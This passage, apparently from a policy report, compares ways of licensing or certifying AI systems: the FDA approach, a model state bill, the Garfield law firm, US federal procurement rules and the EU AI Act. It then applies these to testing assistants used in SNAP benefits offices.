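The FDA borrows from the way clinicians qualify but would still approve the AI system as a product. Other proposals would give the system something closer to a clinician's licence. In November 2025, Bressman and colleagues mapped each part of that licence onto AI. This approach is attractive because the parts make up for one another's weaknesses. A limited scope, for example, reduces the harm from any flaws that the exam and supervised practice missed.

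The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, has drafted a model bill for state legislatures that keeps some of these parts and adds a strict timetable. An AI system would first receive a two-year provisional licence. To receive a full licence, it would have to perform at the level of a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state missed a 90-day deadline, the system would receive the licence automatically. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills on licensing medical AI.

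Two years of provisional practice could produce better evidence than any exam, if someone independent reviews the cases. The standard for graduation is harder to apply. Courts use the standard of a reasonably prudent professional to judge one person's conduct in one case, after the facts are known. A licensing board would have to turn it into a pass mark for thousands of cases, and decide whether a system passes if it is better than a prudent doctor at most tasks but much worse at one.

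The deadline is the weakest part of the bill, because a licence issued by default after 90 days is no evidence of the system's expertise. A patient could not tell which licensed systems the board had examined. The deadline has a reasonable purpose, since a board could otherwise block a useful system by never deciding, perhaps to protect the profession it regulates. But a state could put pressure on a slow board in other ways, such as refunding the fee or passing the application to an outside examiner.

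The strongest organised opposition comes from doctors. In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies stating that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and that physicians should oversee its use in patient care. These policies leave little room for licensing AI to practise independently. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, on Utah's pilot of autonomous prescribing. Whyte wrote that physicians must trust that someone has rigorously evaluated a system before it becomes part of patient care.

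Doctors have a financial interest in this question, because a licensed AI system could compete with them. Their argument about accountability does not depend on that interest, since the threat of discipline gives physicians, but not AI systems, a reason to take care. But requiring a physician to oversee the system protects patients only if she can recognise its mistakes, something the CalFresh caseworkers often could not do. The AMA has called on the FDA to adopt risk-based oversight of the devices themselves.

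### Law firms, public buyers and European product rules

In May 2025, England's regulator of solicitors, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, authorised Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Because it authorised the firm, with named solicitors accountable for the work, the regulator avoided the question of whether software can hold a licence. Before authorising Garfield, it sought reassurance about how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and manage the risk of invented material. The system needs the client's approval before each step and does not propose case law, which language models are prone to make up.

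Garfield's authorisation rests mainly on its procedures, its narrow scope and the people behind it, not on a published error rate. This is reasonable for small debts, where the work follows a set court process and the client sees each document before it goes out. The regulator can also discipline the firm and its solicitors. The same approach would be less suitable for work where clients could not tell that a document was wrong.

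Governments often have to do their own checks on the AI systems they buy. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. If a supplier will not give access to the model or its data, the agency can test the service by sending it questions and examining the answers. The agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement with a written justification, so the same agency can choose a product, examine it and exempt it from part of the examination.

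The EU's AI Act uses the method of product safety law. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Before a provider can put such a system on the market, it has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For benefits systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so the result is its own declaration rather than outside certification. False declarations can lead to penalties.

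A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so the declaration applies to the system as the provider assessed it. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An assistant that only explains the rules to applicants may fall outside the high-risk category, even though it could discourage an eligible family from applying.

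The table compares these arrangements with the medical proposals.

| Arrangement | Main proof | Who examines | Scope | What ends or reopens approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper | Tests of ten elements, then confirmation in realistic use | Manufacturer and independent markers; the FDA decides | A device's intended use | Certain changes, or poor results in monitoring |
| Cicero model bill | Performance during provisional practice | The state, unless it misses its deadline | Medical practice | The provisional licence lasts two years |
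| Garfield | Procedures, limits and accountable solicitors | The solicitors' regulator | Small debt claims | Action by the regulator |
| US federal procurement | Tests and an impact assessment | The agency that uses the system | The agency's planned use | The agency's own decision |
| EU rules for benefits systems | Documents and tests against legal requirements | The provider | The stated purpose | A substantial modification |

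### What a benefits office could copy

Much of the FDA's method would work for SNAP. A benefits certifier could use the ten elements with few changes, test the finished assistant and fix the pass marks in advance. It could also use the grid to decide how much evidence to require, a step the FDA has not yet taken for medicine. An assistant that explains general rules might need only a good set of test questions and a specialist's review of its answers. Before approving an assistant that advises families on whether to apply, the certifier would also check a sample of thousands of cases for answers that wrongly discourage families from applying, and watch real applicants use the assistant.

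A shadow deployment is an obvious next step for an assistant that drafts decisions. The assistant would process live applications while caseworkers decided them as usual, without seeing its drafts. When the two disagreed, a quality control reviewer would decide the case without knowing which answer came from the assistant. The certifier would then need a trial to find out whether caseworkers catch the assistant's mistakes. The certifier would have good reason to refuse to certify the assistant for issuing denials without a human decision, since a mistaken denial is so harmful and a caseworker can review every denial first.

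The parts of the medical model that depend on a profession are harder to copy. SNAP caseworkers have no national licence, so there is no existing exam to use, no agreed definition of a median practitioner and no board that can bar anyone from practising. SNAP's written rules can make up for some of these gaps. Doctors often have to infer the right treatment from incomplete research, but questions about SNAP's asset limits and benefit formula have definite answers, and hearing officers settle many disputed cases. A certifier can therefore mark most answers against the law instead of against other people's performance.

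The lack of an outside regulator is a bigger problem. A state agency may choose the assistant, pay for it, write the manual it relies on and then judge whether it works. An agency that has spent heavily on a product has a reason to approve it, and New York City was slow to withdraw its faulty chatbot. Also, if the manual misstates federal law, an assistant that repeats the error will pass the agency's test and give every affected household wrong advice.

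A state could reduce the conflict by having people outside the agency set the test and mark the answers. Quality control staff from another state would know the federal rules and have no stake in the purchase, and legal aid lawyers would probably notice where the manual departs from the law. Publishing the results would also make a failure harder to ignore.

States could share test cases on the federal rules, because those rules are largely the same everywhere. If ten states each wanted 3,000 cases on the federal rules and 300 on their own rules, they would need 33,000 cases working separately but only 6,000 if they shared the federal ones. This works only if all ten use the same model, instructions and settings. A state that changed any of these would have a different finished product and would need to repeat at least a sample of the federal cases.

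The examiner also needs the power to suspend the assistant, or the benefits office could keep using it after it fails a test. No medical board or device regulator will suspend a benefits office's assistant, so the state has to give the examiner that power. It can do so in the purchase contract, along with a right to test the assistant, before it commits any money.
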